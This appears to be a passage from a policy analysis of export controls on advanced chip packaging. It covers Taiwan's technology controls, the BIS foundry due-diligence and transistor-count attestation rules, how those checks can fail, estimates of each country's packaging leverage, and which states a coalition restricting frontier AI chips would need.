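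### Taiwan controls know-how more than packaging services

In December 2023 Taiwan's government named 22 core technologies that it wanted to keep from leaking abroad. Taipei Times (2023) reports that the list includes advanced packaging and testing, and related materials and equipment. TrendForce's *Taiwan Lists 22 Critical Technologies to Face Strict Controls* (2023) includes heterogeneous integration among them, which is the joining of different kinds of die in one package.

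According to DIGITIMES, Taiwan's National Security Act defines a core technology partly by the harm that would follow if it reached foreign countries, mainland China or hostile forces. The list of core technologies therefore doesn't concern China alone. But the government said existing rules would still govern overseas factories and technical cooperation, so the list does not by itself bar TSMC from packaging chips in Arizona.

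Taiwan added ten technologies to its control list on core tech exports on 31 December 2024, according to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026*. Chuang and Ke report in *Taiwan expands control list on core tech exports to China* that one of the ten is the design of dense links between small dies, and that companies and individuals who break the rules face severe criminal penalties.

According to Chambers, people who have worked on government-funded research into these technologies within the past three years may also need permission to enter mainland China. This requirement might not stop an engineer whose research TSMC funded. SJ Semiconductor has already hired from TSMC, so the gap could matter.

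Taiwan keeps a list of foreign organisations that its exporters need permission to supply. It added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan's Export Controls on Huawei and SMIC* (2025). Taiwan therefore has the institutions to refuse named Chinese buyers. But refusing Nvidia or Google would anger the United States, the country Taiwan relies on most for its defence.

### How American law reaches plants abroad

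The main American tool is the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control a foreign-made item if certain American technology went into making it. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) argues that this forces other countries to comply in practice, whether or not their governments have agreed.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended this approach. It added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and blacklisted 140 more organisations, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024). It also began controlling HBM as a separate product. Before that, export controls mostly covered finished accelerators, and a Chinese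 packager could buy the memory separately.

The equipment rules can cover a machine built outside the United States because it contains a chip made with American tools. The text in the Federal Register (2024) counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of making that chip. BIS also presumes that every chip was made with at least one American tool, so for the listed types of equipment, a single chip in the control system is enough to count as a warning sign.

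These rules cover only listed equipment and particular buyers, so whether they apply to a packaging machine depends on how it is classified and where it is going. They also largely exempt exports from countries whose governments have their own controls, a group that includes Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan or Malaysia. The United States therefore relies more on Japan's cooperation to restrict Japanese machines than on South Korea's to restrict Korean ones.

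### The rule that made packagers vouch for chips

The American rule that involves packagers most directly is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It came out in January 2025, after Sophgo had obtained dies from TSMC that ended up with Huawei. (BIS issued a correcting amendment in February.)

Under the rule, BIS presumes that any processor or other logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre or newer process is a controlled data-centre chip when a foundry or packager wants to export it. This presumption covers many harmless chips, so the rule gives three ways to overcome it.

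The first depends on who designed the chip. BIS listed 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet. Designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries could also qualify as "authorized" if they let the foundry report on them to BIS. Since 13 April 2026, that status lasts only 180 days from the day a designer applies for approval.

The second applies when the foundry itself packages the chip outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The foundry can then attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the package contains no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

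The third works the same way, except that an approved OSAT does the packaging and makes the attestation. BIS named 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung, Intel and TSMC. It does not accept companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.

A company estimates each die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre, then adds up the counts for all the dies in the package. If a process fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion, which is under the limit. If the customer has four of these dies joined in one package, the total is 100 billion.

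### Why a packaging plant is a good place to check, and how the check fails

The foundry in that example sees only an order for medium-sized dies. The packager sees all four dies, any HBM beside them and the size of the finished product. It also knows who is paying and where the packages are going. In Farrell and Newman's terms, packaging can be a panopticon as well as a chokepoint.

Few suppliers can easily tell which chips their products end up in. Ajinomoto, for example, sells film to a substrate maker and may never learn which chip it is used in. Japan could cut off film to a whole country, but it would struggle to stop film reaching one particular accelerator.

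The check fails if the dies never reach a packager that will report them. Huawei had its stock of TSMC dies packaged into accelerators in China, where no packager is on the American list of approved companies. The January 2025 rule would have required TSMC to get a licence to send those dies to Sophgo, because Sophgo is Chinese and no approved company was going to package them. A front company with a plausible address outside China would have been harder to catch.

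A packager can also count transistors correctly and still deliver to a shell company, because the count doesn't show who is behind an order. BIS chose transistor counts largely because companies can verify them. It acknowledges that customers may lie about a chip's performance, that contracts can stop a foundry from examining a design, and that performance is hard to judge from the design anyway.

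A determined buyer can also stay under the limit by putting one die in each package and connecting thousands of packages with cables. At the density above, a 290-square-millimetre die counts as 29 billion transistors. This would be a poor substitute for a large accelerator, but it might be worth doing for a buyer with no legal alternative.

Most accelerators don't need the packager's attestation because their designers are on the approved list. The check therefore mainly covers smaller designers. This is sensible if BIS has vetted the big ones well, but it means the packager's check won't catch a mistake in that vetting.

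### What had changed by December 2026

For much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear how much of the foundry rule still applied. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* (August 2026), the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes that announcement as concerning the AI Diffusion Rule, a different measure that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide.

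The confusion is understandable because the two rules worked together. The foundry rule presumed that a chip was controlled, and the Diffusion Rule required a licence to send controlled chips almost anywhere. Without the Diffusion Rule, the presumption could remain in force but have little effect on shipments to most countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, complained that TSMC might be able to send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

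BIS answered part of this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry rule's presumption. It also keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The new rule also gives packagers' attestations less weight. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다*, 이형두 (2026) reports for the Korean newspaper ETNews that designers can no longer use either of the two attestation routes if they or their ultimate parent are in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers now have to be approved or authorized themselves, or their foundry needs a licence.

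Honest packagers lose some business as a result. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean, and 이형두 reports that small designers without approval of their own were the main users of the attestation routes. A front company in a country on neither list can still rely on a packager's attestation if it hides its Chinese owner.

Sending advanced chips to those five countries now also requires a licence, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment. Intel's Penang plant should therefore receive dies more easily than a Malaysian-owned plant. Malaysia may get a large accelerator packaging line and still have little control over what reaches it. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

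The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so some of the details may change.

### Withdrawing one country at a time

One way to measure a state's leverage is to calculate how much output would be lost without its plants or inputs. The table below does this roughly, using the capacity estimates from earlier sections and several assumptions.

- Packaging is the binding constraint, and dies and memory stay available.
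- The 2026 figures count TSMC and its outside partners, with Amkor's lines in South Korea.
- The 2028 ranges run from the case in which every plan outside Taiwan is a year late to the case in which all are on time. Amkor's growth in 2028 is all in Arizona.
- The rest of the world can add 60,000 wafers per month of capacity each year, as TSMC did in 2026.
- If Taiwan's plants go, the first replacement lines take 20 months, made up of eight for the tools to arrive and a year to reach volume. In the other cases, expansion already under way in Taiwan fills the gap.

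| What is withdrawn | Output lost, end of 2026 | Months to replace | Output lost, end of 2028 | Months to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's plants | 85–88% | About 52 | 69–87% | About 71 |
| South Korea's plants | 12–15% | About 5 | 10–13% | About 8 |
| American plants | None | None | 0–21% | Up to 16 |
| Malaysia's plants | None | None | 0–8% | Up to 6 |
| Japan's film | 95% or more | Up to 48 | 95% or more | Up to 48 |

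Taiwan's plants would take longer to replace in 2028 than in 2026, even though Taiwan's share would be smaller, because Taiwan keeps building. The world would have to replace about 255,000 wafers per month of capacity instead of about 160,000. The assumption that companies could add 60,000 wafers per month of capacity each year is optimistic if they had just lost TSMC's Taiwanese engineers.

Without Taiwan, only 22,000 to 27,500 wafers per month of advanced packaging capacity would be left in 2026. If the plans for 2028 are on time, 115,000 would be left, about as much as TSMC had in the autumn of 2026, but if they are late, 37,500 would be left.

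These figures apply when Taiwan's plants are lost to a blockade or an earthquake. If Taiwan's government could also order TSMC to stop its lines in Arizona, the loss in the on-time case would rise from 69% to 85%. A buyer who fears a political decision in Taipei therefore gains much less from TSMC's American plants than from Amkor's or Intel's.

South Korea is more important than its row suggests. Its packaging lines are replaceable within months, but two of the three large HBM makers are Korean, and most of TSMC's packages would be useless without their memory.

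Malaysia's 8% is based on the earlier illustration in which Intel adds the equivalent of 30,000 wafers a month, with all of that capacity placed in Penang. The table omits Samsung's lines and Intel's other lines because neither company publishes comparable capacity figures.

Japan could stop nearly every plant in the world by withholding its film, but only after stocks ran out. A rival film might pass its tests in less than the four years Ajinomoto needs for a new plant. Withholding glass cloth would do less damage because ordinary glass is a workable substitute.

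The table has no row for American technology because nobody publishes how many American machines each packaging plant uses or how long they would run without service. Besides, Washington mostly uses its control over this technology to stop plants from working for particular customers, while letting them serve everyone else.

### Which states a coalition would need

Under Farrell and Newman's condition, a group of governments that wants to decide who gets frontier AI chips must together have authority over every important hub. How many governments that takes depends on whether they want to secure their own supply or deny chips to someone else.

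The coalition needs enough packaging capacity among its members to supply itself. In 2026, it cannot do this without Taiwan. By the end of 2028, a coalition of the United States and South Korea might be able to package a useful number of accelerators without Taiwan, but it would still need Japanese film and glass cloth, and a source of processor dies. New plants reduce the number of governments that can extract concessions from such a coalition by threatening its supply.

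Denying a country packaging is harder, because even a small leak can be enough. A tenth of South Korea's lines is about 2,200 wafers a month, or 1% of the world's capacity. At 20 three-reticle packages per wafer and a 90% yield, those lines could package about 475,000 accelerators a year. Losing that capacity would hardly affect Nvidia, but it could make a large difference to a country that had dies and nowhere to package them.

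A coalition to withhold advanced packaging needs every state with a suitable packaging line that the other members can't control. In 2026 those states are Taiwan and South Korea. The coalition also needs the United States to restrict its own companies and technology. Japan isn't strictly required because it has no high-volume line, but withholding its materials would give the coalition a second way to stop a plant that kept supplying packaging.

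The plants due by 2028 add few governments to the list of those that could withhold packaging. TSMC's and Amkor's new lines are in Arizona, and Intel owns the plant in Penang. Malaysia could defect by taking over the Penang plant or shielding it from American orders, but Intel's engineers, spare parts and dies would probably soon stop arriving. Of the countries outside China that plan large-scale accelerator packaging, only Japan could soon have a new domestically owned line, if Rapidus succeeds, and a coalition would want Japan as a member anyway.

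The packaging plants now being built mostly make Taiwan less indispensable and give the United States more control. They add few members that a coalition to withhold packaging would need, and only one plausible new defector. That would change if an independent packager in Malaysia, Singapore or India learnt to put HBM beside a large processor. That country would then have to join the coalition or comply with its rules, and its government could ask for something in return.

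The Asia Group's argument suggests that the United States doesn't need formal coalition members, because its technology rules bind foreign companies anyway. That works as long as packagers need American tools and the American market. But each use of the rules gives foreign companies another reason to stop using American parts in their machines. Packaging can do without those parts more easily than the newest chip fabrication can, since several countries make bonders, grinders and saws. A coalition whose members had agreed to the controls and could enforce them under their own laws would take longer to set up, but companies would find its controls harder to escape.

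Withholding packaging alone does little against China, which has its own packaging firms. A coalition would also have to withhold dies and memory, which requires Taiwan and South Korea, and tools, which requires Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Packaging plants in those countries can still help detect diverted dies, provided the dies pass through them.
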